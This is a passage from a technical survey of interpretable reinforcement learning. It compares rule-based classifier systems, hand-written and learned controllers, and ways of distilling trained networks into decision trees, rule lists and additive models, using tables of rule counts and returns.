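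Rule C is also easy to misread as advice to push left, when it only predicts what would happen if the car did. XCS keeps accurate rules about bad actions as well as good ones, because it has to compare them.

### From thousands of rules to a few dozen

Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Independent Rule Fitnesses in a Learning Classifier System*, explain why the rule populations become so large. Having many rules often helps the search, so systems like XCS keep far more than the problem requires, including poor ones. Subsumption removes a rule only if another one covers it completely, so rules that partly overlap can all remain. Shiraishi, Hayamizu and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems*, point out that conditions whose shape fits the problem badly also increase the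 number of rules, as they do in decision trees.

Compaction removes redundant rules after training, as long as the predictions do not get worse. According to Heider and colleagues, most compaction methods work only for classification, where the output is a category.

*Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata, 2026) shows how much rule counts can differ between systems. Its comparison includes XCSF, a relative of XCS whose rules predict a number with a linear formula; KACS, the researchers' own system; and published results for SupRB, which Heider's group designed to produce small rule sets. The table gives the average number of rules.

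| Task (number of features) | XCSF | KACS | XCSF after compaction | SupRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output (4) | 1,898 | 1,927 | 1,923 | 5.5 |
| Airfoil noise (5) | 2,000 | 1,434 | 1,618 | 43.3 |
| Concrete strength (8) | 2,837 | 1,416 | 482 | 42.1 |
| Cooling needs of buildings (8) | 2,985 | 1,014 | 708 | 20.1 |
| Protein structure (9) | 3,001 | 1,405 | not reported | 45.7 |
| Parkinson's symptoms (18) | 4,422 | 3,564 | not reported | 38.8 |

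The last two columns come from an earlier study with different settings, so the drop from 2,837 to 482 rules for concrete strength is not due to compaction alone. About 1,900 rules remained for the power plant even after compaction, although the data are almost linear and Heider and colleagues consider a single rule enough for acceptable predictions.

The rules are also longer than those in the MountainCar example. An XCSF rule for concrete strength has a lower and an upper limit for each of eight features, plus nine weights in its formula, or 25 numbers in total. The population of 2,837 rules has about 71,000 numbers, 50 times the 1,419 in the MountainCar network.

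KACS uses simple rules, each of which tests a single quantity and has only two weights. It relies on the theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and functions of one variable. When KACS predicts concrete strength, its rules form 153 groups, and a reader can plot each group as a curve. But 136 of these curves feed into the other 17, and every prediction depends on all 153. Shiraishi and colleagues say that a KACS population of about 1,000 or more rules should not be treated as a directly readable list, and they do not claim that KACS as a whole is easier to understand than XCSF.

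SupRB separates the search for good rules from the choice of which ones to use. It first looks for rules that are accurate and cover a large region, and adds them to a pool. A genetic algorithm then selects a subset of the pool, weighing prediction error against the number of rules, so that if two subsets have the same error, the smaller one scores better. In Heider and colleagues' experiments, SupRB ran these two steps 32 times and added four rules each time, so the final model's rules came from a pool of at most 128.

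This reduction does not always lower accuracy. When Heider and colleagues compared SupRB with XCSF on the first four tasks, XCSF had the lower error on two and SupRB on one, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. For the other two tasks in the table, error is on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1. SupRB had a higher error than uncompacted XCSF for Parkinson's symptoms (0.31 compared with 0.09) and a lower error for protein structure (0.63 compared with 0.74). These results come from separate experiments, so only the large difference for Parkinson's symptoms deserves much weight.

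SupRB's models are still hard to read. When several rules match, SupRB blends their predictions, as XCSF does. Its 42 rules for concrete strength have 25 numbers each, or about 1,000 in total. But a person could go through the rules one by one in an afternoon.

All six tasks are supervised regression, in which the training data include the correct answers. They involve no rewards or actions, so the counts are only indirect evidence about reinforcement-learning agents. A system like XCS needs separate predictions for each action, including bad ones, which tends to increase the number of rules. But a task with two features, such as MountainCar, may need far fewer rules than one with eighteen.

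### Hand-written controllers and trained networks

Engelhardt and colleagues compared hand-written and learned rules on MountainCar, its variant with adjustable force, and CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole by moving left or right. They wrote rules and trained networks for each task, then fitted decision trees to the recorded actions of both the rules and the networks, allowing at most three tests per decision. The table gives average returns over five repetitions of 100 episodes.

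| Task | Hand-written rules | Tree fitted to them | Network | Tree fitted to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −106.4 | −107.5 | −101.1 | −105.3 |
| MountainCar, adjustable force | 90.5 | 90.6 | 91.4 | 91.1 |
| CartPole, up to 200 steps | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Pendulum | none written | none | −154.2 | −1,241.2 |

The trees fitted to the hand-written rules are a useful control because they show what happens to a person's rules when someone recovers them from behaviour alone. In MountainCar, the tree recovers the position threshold almost exactly, as −0.4880 instead of −0.4887, but it replaces the researchers' condition "if the velocity is zero" with two tests on either side of zero, at −0.00000306 and 0.000006278. The car behaves nearly the same, but a reader can't tell from the tree that these tests identify the first step. Since no neural network was involved, the extraction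 itself must have obscured the meaning of the condition.

The CartPole rules lost their order as well. The researchers' rules start by asking whether the pole is nearly upright:

- If it is nearly upright and hardly rotating, do the opposite of the previous push.
- If it is nearly upright but rotating faster, push in the direction of the rotation.
- Otherwise, push towards the side where the pole is leaning.

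The first rule exists because CartPole has no "do nothing" action, and alternating pushes roughly cancel out. The fitted tree has six leaves, like the original, but its first split is on the direction of the previous push. The tree and the original rules choose the same action in most states but not all, although Engelhardt and colleagues say careful inspection shows that they represent the same decision process. They differ, for instance, when the pole is leaning right by 0.1 radians and swinging back at 0.5 radians per second, and the previous push was to the left. The original rules then push right, while the tree pushes left. Such states must be rare, since both versions earn the maximum return.

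The tree fitted to the CartPole network led to a better set of rules than the researchers' own. It had seven leaves and thresholds such as 0.001407 and −0.001822. The researchers noticed a simple pattern in it: if the pole is rotating more slowly than 0.08 radians per second, push towards the side it is leaning to, and otherwise push in the direction it is rotating. To make the tree this readable, they rounded the thresholds and dropped a branch that they expected to matter very rarely. In a longer version of the task, with a maximum return of 500, the simplified rule averaged 499, compared with 488 for their original rules. It is also shorter and does not use the previous push.

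In the pendulum task, the agent has to swing a pole up from any position and hold it upright. Engelhardt and colleagues had no hand-written rules for this task, and the small trees fitted to the network failed badly. Engelhardt's team says a different description of the state might still allow a simple solution. The successful comparisons all come from tasks that people could already solve with a few rules. The researchers call the extracted trees understandable because the trees resemble their own rules, but they did not test whether readers could understand them.

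### Nine rules for Wumpus World

*Interpreting Deep Q-Networks* (Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues, 2024) used Wumpus World to compare a hand-written logic agent with three networks trained by Q-learning. In this textbook puzzle, an agent searches a cave for gold and has to bring it back to the entrance. The cave is a grid, and entering a square with a pit or a monster, the Wumpus, is fatal. The agent notices a breeze next to a pit, a stench next to the Wumpus and a glitter where the gold is.

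The logic agent keeps a record of every square. If it detects no breeze, it records that the neighbouring squares have no pits. If it detects a breeze and only one neighbouring square can have a pit, it records that the pit is there. To choose an action, it checks twelve conditions in a fixed order. For example, it picks up the gold if it detects a glitter, and it chooses a safe new square over one it has already visited.

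In 10,000 random caves of four by four squares, the logic agent won 50.75% of the games. The best network, which received maps of everything it had perceived, won 45.22%, and the two networks without maps won 31.54% and 38.03%. Pawlicki and colleagues call the performance similar, which is fair only for the best network in caves of this size. The logic agent also never died, while the best network died in about 15% of the games. In caves of seven by seven squares, the logic agent won 64.43% and the network 15.21%.

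The researchers then fitted a decision tree to each agent's recorded decisions and turned every path through the tree into a rule. This produced 9 rules for the logic agent and 12, 12 and 13 for the networks. They counted two rules as a match if at least 60% of the distinct conditions in the pair appeared in both rules. For example, one network turns when there is a stench, no breeze and no glitter, and it is not at the entrance. One of the logic agent's rules has the same four conditions plus "no bump", so the two rules share four of five conditions, or 80%. By this measure, 4, 5 and 7 of the networks' rules matched the logic agent's, and the best network had 7 matches.

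These matches are weak evidence about the agents, because the trees reproduced only about 70% of their decisions. The tree for the logic agent was fitted to the agent's current observations but not to its notes. Under one of the nine resulting rules, the agent turns if it is at the entrance without the gold and notices neither a breeze nor a bump. Every game starts in this situation, since there is never a pit next to the entrance, and turning does not change it. An agent that followed the nine rules would therefore keep turning on the first square until time ran out. The original agent moves on because it has noted that the next square is safe. The rules extracted from the best network have the same flaw.

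Results from larger caves also show that agents with similar rules can differ in ability. In a second experiment, 7 of the best network's 15 rules matched the logic agent's in caves of four by four squares, and 16 of 17 matched in seven-by-seven caves. Yet in the larger caves, the network won less than a quarter as often as the logic agent.

### What an author adds

The logic agent's original program is much easier to understand than the nine rules extracted from it, although both consist of conditions and actions. The original uses names such as "good cell" for a safe, unvisited square, and its order shows priorities. The names and priorities were lost when the researchers reconstructed the rules from behaviour, as they were in Engelhardt and colleagues' trees. People who write rules can also answer questions about them, at least for a while. But as MYCIN shows, they often leave out their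 reasons, sometimes because they cannot state them. People who later take over the rules then face much the same task as someone reading learned rules.

The practical benefit is clearest when the logic agent fails, which it does in about half of its games. A programmer can see why from its list of conditions. Returning to a visited square has priority over entering a doubtful one, so when no safe new square is left, the agent wanders between old ones until the game ends. The programmer can also see where to intervene, and can predict that simply swapping the two priorities would make the agent take risks while safe squares remained elsewhere.

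The networks had no such place to intervene, so Pawlicki and colleagues had to change the rewards. To make one network take more risks, they raised the reward for visiting a new square from 50 to 120 and cut the penalty for dying from 1,000 to 100, among other changes. The new network won more often. It also survived more often, in 79% of games compared with 72%, which few people would have predicted from the smaller penalty for dying.

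Hand-written rules require somebody who knows what to write. Where people did know, the gaps in return were small, about five steps in MountainCar and 11 points out of 500 in CartPole. The pendulum network, however, learned to do something for which the researchers had no rules. Hand-written rules are also hard to keep up to date. As products and machines changed, DEC's engineers had to revise thousands of rules a year, whereas a learning system can train on new data. But retraining may produce a rather different rule set, and anyone who relied on understanding the old one then has to start again.

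A system can also combine learned and hand-written rules. In their work on decision support for a plastics manufacturer, Heider and colleagues suggest starting from a troubleshooting guide that machine operators already use and improve with their feedback. Each path through the guide can become a rule in a learning classifier system, before or after training, to cover situations with too few examples to learn from. The researchers expect operators to trust these rules more than the learned ones, because the guide draws on their colleagues' experience.

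## How is a trained network turned into rules?

The usual way to turn a trained network into rules is distillation, in which a simpler model, called the student, learns to imitate the network, called the teacher. The student learns only from the actions the teacher chooses in particular states, so the method works regardless of the network's internal structure. The hard part is deciding which states to include in the training data and which of the student's mistakes matter most.

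### Copying recorded actions

The simplest method is to record the actions of the trained network (the teacher) and fit a decision tree (the student) to the records. Engelhardt and colleagues did this for MountainCar. The records cover only states the teacher reaches, so one mistake can take the student into a state for which it has no examples, where a second mistake is more likely than the first. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the term covariate shift for this drift into unfamiliar states.

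Drift can turn a low error rate into many mistakes. Suppose a student errs in one of every 1,000 states that the teacher visits, and an episode lasts 200 steps. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the student would make an average of 0.2 per episode. If every action after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 19. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a student with error rate ε on the teacher's states can make up to T²ε mistakes in an episode of T steps, which is 40 in this example. In some tasks, the number of mistakes does grow with the square of the episode length.

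Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, observed the drift in LunarLander, where the agent has to set a spacecraft down gently. The students were ordered rule lists, with thresholds set by dividing each of the eight features into 2 to 12 intervals. With more intervals, the copied list agreed with the teacher more often in the states the teacher visited. But its return stayed between −467 and −240, compared with the teacher's average of 221, and nearly every landing failed. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a pendulum with two joints, plain copying worked about as well as more careful methods because small errors matter little in that task.

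### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects training data in the states that the student itself reaches. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a first student to them.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up what the teacher would do in each of these states, and add the answers to the data.
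4. Fit a new student to all the data so far, and go back to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the student that performs best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a human driver as the teacher, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the teacher. Labelling the states in step 3 is tedious for a human driver. DAgger suits rule extraction particularly well because the teacher there is a trained network, which can label a million states with little computation.

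It also has a better guarantee. The student falls short of the teacher by at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the student's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. When one wrong action can ruin the whole episode, u is about as large as T, and the limit is no better than for plain copying. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, being able to question the teacher brings no improvement.

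LunarLander falls in between. DAgger raised the rule list's return to −201 with two intervals per feature and to 155 with twelve, well below the teacher's 221.

### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher alike, although some are harmless and others lose the game. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example in which this leads to the wrong choice. Here is that example with specific numbers filled in.

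An agent starts in the middle of a corridor with squares numbered from −9 to 9 and has 30 steps. Stepping down at square −8 earns 30, and reaching square 9 earns 29.5. Either ends the episode. An agent that walks past −8 to the left end earns nothing. The teacher therefore walks left to −8 and steps down. The student is so simple that it can only learn "always left" or "always right".

| Student | Squares visited | Agreements with the teacher | Return |
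|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 to −9 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 to 9 | 1 of 10 | 29.5 |

A method that counts disagreements picks "always left". The ranking reverses if each action is charged for what it costs:

V(s) − Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the return the teacher can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) is the teacher's Q-value for the student's action a, assuming the teacher takes over afterwards. Moving right from any of squares 0 to 7 loses no return, because there is still time to turn round. Moving right from square 8 loses 0.5. "Always left" makes one mistake, at −8, which loses 30. Over an episode, these losses add up to exactly the gap between the teacher's return and the student's.

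Garrido-Merchán found a similar mismatch in a key-and-door puzzle small enough for exact calculation. The extracted rules disagreed with the teacher in 5% of the states the teacher visited. For that rate of disagreement, the standard worst-case formula allows a loss of about 990, although no return in the puzzle can exceed 1. The rules' actual return was 0.07 higher than the teacher's.

Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, follows DAgger but changes the way it fits the tree. It draws a new training set from the collected data at random, and the chance of drawing a state is proportional to the weight

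w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where the minimum is over all actions. The weight is the most that a single action can lose in that state. Suppose the two actions in CartPole have Q-values of 190 and 189 when the pole is upright, and 150 and 5 when it is about to fall. The weights are 1 and 145, so VIPER draws the second state 145 times as often. It then fits the tree with CART, a standard program that splits the data, one test at a time, so as to separate the actions as cleanly as possible. If the teacher has no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of its action probabilities instead.

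The weight is a cruder measure than the charge in the corridor example, because it assumes the worst action regardless of which one the student would take. This makes no difference in CartPole, which has two actions and therefore only one possible mistake. In the corridor, stepping down anywhere except at −8 ends the episode with nothing, so all squares from −8 to 8 get a weight of 30, and a weighted count of mistakes still favours "always left". Bastani and colleagues prove a guarantee for a more general method, Q-DAgger, but the proof needs a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have. VIPER is a heuristic based on Q-DAgger.

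When several agents have to cooperate, applying VIPER to each of them separately trains each tree as if its partners were still the original networks. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, point out that this captures coordination poorly, especially when the trees are shallow. Their algorithm grows all the trees together, one level at a time. Before each split, it predicts what the other trees will do once finished and drops the examples in which too many of them would be wrong.

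### Small for a solver, large for a reader

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger on the video game Pong. The teacher was a network that played from the screen image, while the trees used features such as the position and velocity of the ball and the paddle. A game's score is the points won minus the points lost, so it ranges from −21 to 21. The table gives the size of the smallest tree that reached each score.

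| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

The researchers think VIPER's trees are smaller because they get the critical states right first. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only one game. Garrido-Merchán later compared ordinary CART trees trained with DAgger to VIPER trees on CartPole and Acrobot, using fifteen teachers for each task. Both kinds of tree beat the rule lists by almost the same margin, 78.5 and 76.2 points on CartPole and 15.0 and 14.0 on Acrobot. VIPER's weighting of critical states therefore made almost no difference to the return, but the experiment did not test whether it made the trees smaller.

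Tree size also depends heavily on the task. In a version of CartPole where the cart has to keep moving right, VIPER achieved a perfect return with only 3 nodes, one test and two leaves. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VIPER as limited to tasks with few features and poorly suited to continuous control. The half-cheetah result suggests that the problem is mainly tree size, since the return fell by only about 4%.

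Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER ("Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction") to produce policies whose properties a program can prove, such as the safety of a controller for a toy version of Pong, rather than trees for people to read. A 769-node tree is small for this purpose. Calculating how far the features can shift in a given state before the tree changes its action took under 3 seconds, compared with at least 36 seconds for DAgger's tree. But a person would have to read 384 tests and 385 leaves, more than in the 340-leaf tree for MountainCar. A patient reader could follow the 127-node tree, which has 64 leaves and loses only one point per game.

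### Mining rules one at a time

A tree has to divide up all the states at once. Rule mining, the main alternative, looks for one good rule at a time. CN2, a rule miner from the 1980s, searches for a rule that covers many examples accurately, sets those examples aside and searches the rest for the next one. It scores each candidate rule by

share of examples covered × (accuracy of the rule − overall share of its action)

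Suppose "go right" is correct in 60% of all examples. A rule that covers 40% of the examples and is correct in 90% of those scores 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.12. A rule that is always correct but covers only 5% scores 0.05 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.02, so CN2 ranks the broader rule higher despite its errors.

*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) adapts the CN2 rule miner to states with several good actions. The teacher gives each action a probability, and every action with at least 90% of the highest probability counts as correct. The rule miner can then use whichever of these actions makes the rules simplest, which removes the arbitrary choices that make many learned policies look irregular.

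The first test was a grid of 20 by 20 squares with a goal in the top right corner and a patch of mud near the centre. In most squares, going up and going right are equally good. When ordinary CN2 was given one of these two moves at random for each such square, it split the grid into several sectors. The adapted version found two rules: go up in the last column, and go right everywhere else. These rules lead straight through the mud, which carries a penalty of 10 points per square, so a second phase added exceptions around it. The final list has seven rules and is optimal.

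For a level of Super Mario Bros., the network's input was 2,400 zeros and ones encoding what is in each of the 100 squares around Mario. The researchers translated these back into names such as "brick" and "red coin" and obtained ten rules. One of them makes Mario go right if there is a brick in one particular square and a red coin in another. Seven of the ten rules make him jump, including the last two, so removing the ninth would change nothing. The list captures what the agent does most of the time, but it makes Mario jump too much and move right too rarely to finish the level.

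The second phase repairs this. The teacher plays an episode, and each state where the rules disagree with it goes into a new training set for the rule responsible. CN2 then splits that rule into more specific ones. One of the refined rules has seven conditions, four of them about what must not be in a certain square. Over 50 episodes, the refined list performed about as well as the network. Coppens and colleagues present the ten rules as an overview, with the refinements as details beneath them. This arrangement is sensible, but the short list is not the one that plays well. The states used for refinement also come from the teacher's episodes, so the method lacks DAgger's protection against drift.

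Garrido-Merchán's experiments allow a rough comparison of the different forms. With three intervals per feature, an ordered list of about 34 rules scored 473 on CartPole, against the teacher's 490. Averaged over all grid sizes, the ordered lists beat a voting rule set in the style of Coppens and colleagues by 59 points on CartPole and 63 on Acrobot. CART and VIPER trees did better still. Garrido-Merchán's explanation is that a tree uses each test for many leaves, whereas a rule list has to repeat it in every rule.

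The features mattered much more than the form of the rules. In another puzzle, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. CART and VIPER trees that tested the coordinates of objects had about 360 and 390 leaves and still earned far less reward than the teacher. With features that describe where things are relative to the agent, trees with 17 and 14 leaves matched the teacher, and a rule list needed only nine rules. But one of the terms in these rules means "the next move on the shortest path to the key", which a search program has to compute. As in Shapiro's chess endgames, part of the complexity has moved from the rules into the terms they use.

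### Soft trees

A soft decision tree replaces the yes-or-no test at each node with a weighted sum of all the features, which it turns into a probability of going left or right. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the tree's output is the average of all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. Small changes in the learned weights change the output gradually, so researchers can train the whole tree like a neural network.

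The weights at a node are called a filter, and they show which features matter there. A soft tree for the Mario agent would have 2,400 weights in every node. Coppens and colleagues chose rules for that task partly because rules refer to what a square contains, while filters show only how important the square is. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) finds that filters are difficult to explain to end users.

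Following the average over all leaves is also difficult, so a common shortcut is to use only the most probable leaf. Bruninx and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses when a soft tree imitates a network that controls a wind farm. A soft tree with three levels of tests reproduced 56% of the variation in the network's actions when it averaged its leaves, but only 27% when it used the most probable one. An ordinary tree of the same depth reproduced 45%, so the soft tree was more accurate only when it averaged its leaves, the form that is hard to read.

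### Pruning by measured return

Fitting a tree to a teacher's actions rewards every split that improves the imitation, even if the split has no effect on the return. Ringer and Tokic allowed their trees up to 1,024 leaves, and the trees generally used them all, even in CartPole, where six leaves proved to be enough. MountainCar was the exception, with 340 leaves.

Their most successful pruning method uses the measured return to decide what can go:

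1. Run the tree and count the visits to each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes, and merge neighbouring leaves that name the same action.
3. Run the smaller tree. Accept it if the return has dropped by no more than a set tolerance since the previous step and is still above a fixed minimum.
4. If the return is too low, restore the nodes, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

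In a version of LunarLander with continuously adjustable engines, the network scored 262. The table shows some of the steps in reducing its full tree to much smaller ones.

| Leaves | Average return | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |

The tree with 32 leaves keeps 87% of the full tree's return and is small enough to print on a page. But the return doesn't fall steadily as the tree shrinks. It drops to 138 at 116 leaves and then recovers, and going from 32 leaves to 31 lowers it by 38 points. The spreads are large, so some of these differences are probably chance. The best-looking tree in a long series may have scored well by luck, so it should be measured again on new episodes.

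Counting visits also makes a branch for emergencies an early candidate for removal, because it gets few visits. The return check protects the branch only if such an emergency occurs in the test episodes. Pruning also can't add what the first tree failed to learn. In half-cheetah, the tree with 1,024 leaves scored 5,023, compared with its teacher's 8,898.

Garrido-Merchán also uses the return to edit rules, but allows additions and changes of order as well as deletions. In the key-and-door puzzle, the program could calculate the exact return of every candidate list and accepted only edits that raised it. It started from fifteen teachers whose training had stopped early. After at most two edits per list, all fifteen lists earned more than their teachers, and fourteen were optimal. The lists agreed with the teachers in only about 71% of the states visited, so they describe the networks poorly.

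### Weighting by value on a wind farm

Bruninx and colleagues applied the idea behind VIPER to controlling a wind farm. The farm sells its power in advance, based on a forecast. If it delivers more or less than promised, it pays or receives a price that is settled every 15 minutes and known only afterwards. Every minute, the controller decides how far to depart from the promised amount. The researchers trained a network for this task and distilled it into an additive model, which is a sum of separate effects. Each effect depends on one or two features, so a reader can view it as a curve or a coloured map.

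The full model has five effects for single features and ten for pairs of features. The researchers used expert knowledge to keep only effects that an operator could justify, which left one single-feature effect and six pair effects. In a final version, they gave more weight to examples in which the network had earned more than a simple price rule would have. They tested all the controllers in a simulation with data from a Belgian offshore wind farm.

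| Controller | Cost (€ per MW per 15 minutes) | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | |
| Price threshold, common in industry | 1.47 | 54% |
| Decision tree with three levels of tests | 0.75 | 77% |
| Additive model, justified effects only | 0.63 | 80% |
| The same, weighted by value | 0.58 | 82% |
| Full additive model | 0.36 | 89% |
| Network | 0.21 | 93% |

The weighting lowered the cost by 8%, although both versions imitated the network's actions equally well. This gain is modest compared with the increase in cost from 0.36 to 0.63 that came from restricting the model to effects that an expert can defend. The weights depend on how much the network earned in an example, whereas VIPER's depend on how much a wrong action could lose. This difference matters because a profitable 15 minutes may be one in which several different actions would have earned as much.

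### Dividing the states into regions

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the states into regions and uses a linear formula to compute the action within each region. Each region has a centre, and a state belongs to the region whose centre is nearest, a division called a Voronoi diagram.

The algorithm starts with a single region and fits its formula to the teacher's recorded actions. It then uses the teacher's Q-values to rate the formula's actions in states far enough from the centre. It groups the lowest-rated states into clusters, makes the middle of each cluster the centre of a new region, and fits all the formulas again. A comparison version places new centres at random. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

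| Task | Network's return | Return with Q-values | Regions | Return with random centres | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar, adjustable force | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander, adjustable engines | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

Using Q-values cuts the number of regions by roughly half to two thirds with little loss of return, and in the walking task the return is higher. The selection is imperfect because a low Q-value can mean either that the formula gave a bad action or that the state is poor whatever the agent does. VIPER avoids this confusion by comparing the actions available in the same state.

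One MountainCar run produced only three regions, with x for position and v for velocity:

| Region | Position of centre | Velocity of centre | Push (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | −0.88 | 0.002 | 30.03v − 8.97x − 6.66 |
| Middle | −0.57 | 0 | 39.95v − 1.85x − 1.57 |
| Right-hand slope | −0.18 | 0.044 | 1 |

At position −0.5, the second formula applies. At a velocity of +0.02 it gives 0.15, a gentle push to the right, and at −0.02 it gives −1.44, which means full power to the left. The formula again pushes the car in the direction it is moving. On the far left, the first formula turns the car round, and on the right-hand slope the car accelerates.

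The regions in this example are easy to picture because they depend almost entirely on position. Positions in MountainCar vary by 1.8 and velocities by only 0.14, so velocity hardly affects which centre is nearest. Measuring velocity on a different scale would therefore move the boundaries. Deproost and colleagues concede that the boundaries may be too complex to give any insight. In LunarLander, a reader would have to compare a state of eight features with about 56 centres just to find the right formula, and the centres and formulas together contain about 1,450 numbers.

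## Can a small tree be learned directly?

When a teacher's policy is too complicated for a small tree to imitate, distillation uses up the tree's few leaves on a failed imitation, even if a different small tree would earn almost as much reward as the teacher. Choosing better training states does not solve this problem. The alternative is to train the tree directly on reward, without a teacher. This is difficult because the usual methods for training networks do not work on trees, which are normally grown by methods that cannot optimize reward.

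### Why reward is a poor guide to a threshold

Training improves a network by changing each of its numbers slightly in the direction that raises the return, which is given by the gradient. This is hard to do with a tree. Suppose a tree for MountainCar has a single test, which pushes the car right if its velocity is above b and left otherwise, and b changes from 0.0100 to 0.0101. If the car never moves at a velocity between these values, its behaviour stays the same and the gradient is zero. If it does, one push changes direction and the rest of the episode changes with it. The return plotted against b is therefore a series of flat steps, and the gradient on one step doesn't show where a higher one lies. Choosing the feature is harder still, because there is nothing halfway between a test on position and a test on velocity.

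Tree-growing programs such as CART don't need gradients, but they do need a fixed set of examples with correct answers. A reinforcement-learning agent isn't given correct answers, and the states it visits change with its policy. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, point out that these changes destabilise trees even more than networks. Changing the test at the top of a tree can send many states to different leaves, whose actions suited other states.

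Trying every tree is also impractical. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, estimate that a grid with 144 squares allows about 10¹⁴ trees with three levels of tests. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, prove that finding the best tree of a given shape is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

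### Training with soft tests

One way to obtain a gradient is to soften the tests during training and harden them afterwards. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with soft trees of the kind used in distillation, but trained them on reward. Each node computes

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·x − φ)))

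where β·x is a weighted sum of the features, φ is the threshold and α sets how steep the transition is. The node gives weight μ to its "true" branch and 1 − μ to its "false" branch. In a tree with one node, the probability of action a is therefore

μ × p_true(a) + (1 − μ) × p_false(a)

When φ changes slightly, this probability changes in proportion to μ(1 − μ), which is largest at the threshold, where μ is 0.5, and almost zero far from it. States near the threshold now determine which way to move it.

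After training, three steps turn the soft tree into an ordinary one. Each node keeps only the feature with the largest weight, the program divides the threshold φ by that weight, and each leaf keeps only its most probable action. This conversion can change the tree's decisions. Suppose a CartPole node gives the pole's angle a weight of 0.6 and its angular velocity a weight of 0.5, with φ = 0.03. The converted node tests only whether the angle is above 0.05. If the pole leans by 0.04 and is falling at 0.3, the original weighted sum is 0.174, well above 0.03, but the new test fails. The conversion replaces a slanted boundary with one parallel to an axis, and because this happens after training, the other nodes are not adjusted to the change.

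Silva and colleagues tried several sizes for each task and reported the best. The table gives average returns. The last column shows the returns of a tree fitted to the best model's recorded actions.

| Task | Network | Soft tree | Soft tree after conversion | Tree fitted to recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| LunarLander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 | −280.9 |
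| Tracking wildfires with drones | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II skirmish | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

Conversion lowers the score by half a point in CartPole and by 186 points in LunarLander. When Marton and colleagues later repeated the procedure, the soft tree again scored 500 in CartPole, but its converted version scored only 128. Vos and Verwer tried differentiable trees on thirteen small tasks and left them out of their comparison because the trees did no better than a random policy. None of those tasks were among Silva's, so the two findings can both be correct. The CartPole retest casts more doubt on Silva's result because it used the same task. Conversion can preserve almost all of a tree's performance, but it does not do so reliably.

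Silva and colleagues also compared Q-learning with policy-gradient methods, and the result influenced later work. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, so an action that turned out better than expected becomes more likely in that state. In a chain of four states where the best threshold is 2.5, the Q-learning update for the threshold is zero at five values, and training can get stuck at the wrong ones. The policy-gradient update is zero at only one value, 2.465. The analysis covers a single node with a single feature, so it is weak evidence about larger trees.

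### Keeping the tests hard

SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, avoids the conversion by using hard tests from the start. Each node computes a sigmoid like the one above for a single feature and rounds it to 0 or 1, so the agent always follows an ordinary tree. The program computes updates as if the rounding had not happened. If the sigmoid gives 0.81, the agent takes the "true" branch, but the update uses the sigmoid's slope at that point. This method, called a straight-through estimate, gives only an approximate gradient, but it lets people read the same tree that the agent followed in training.

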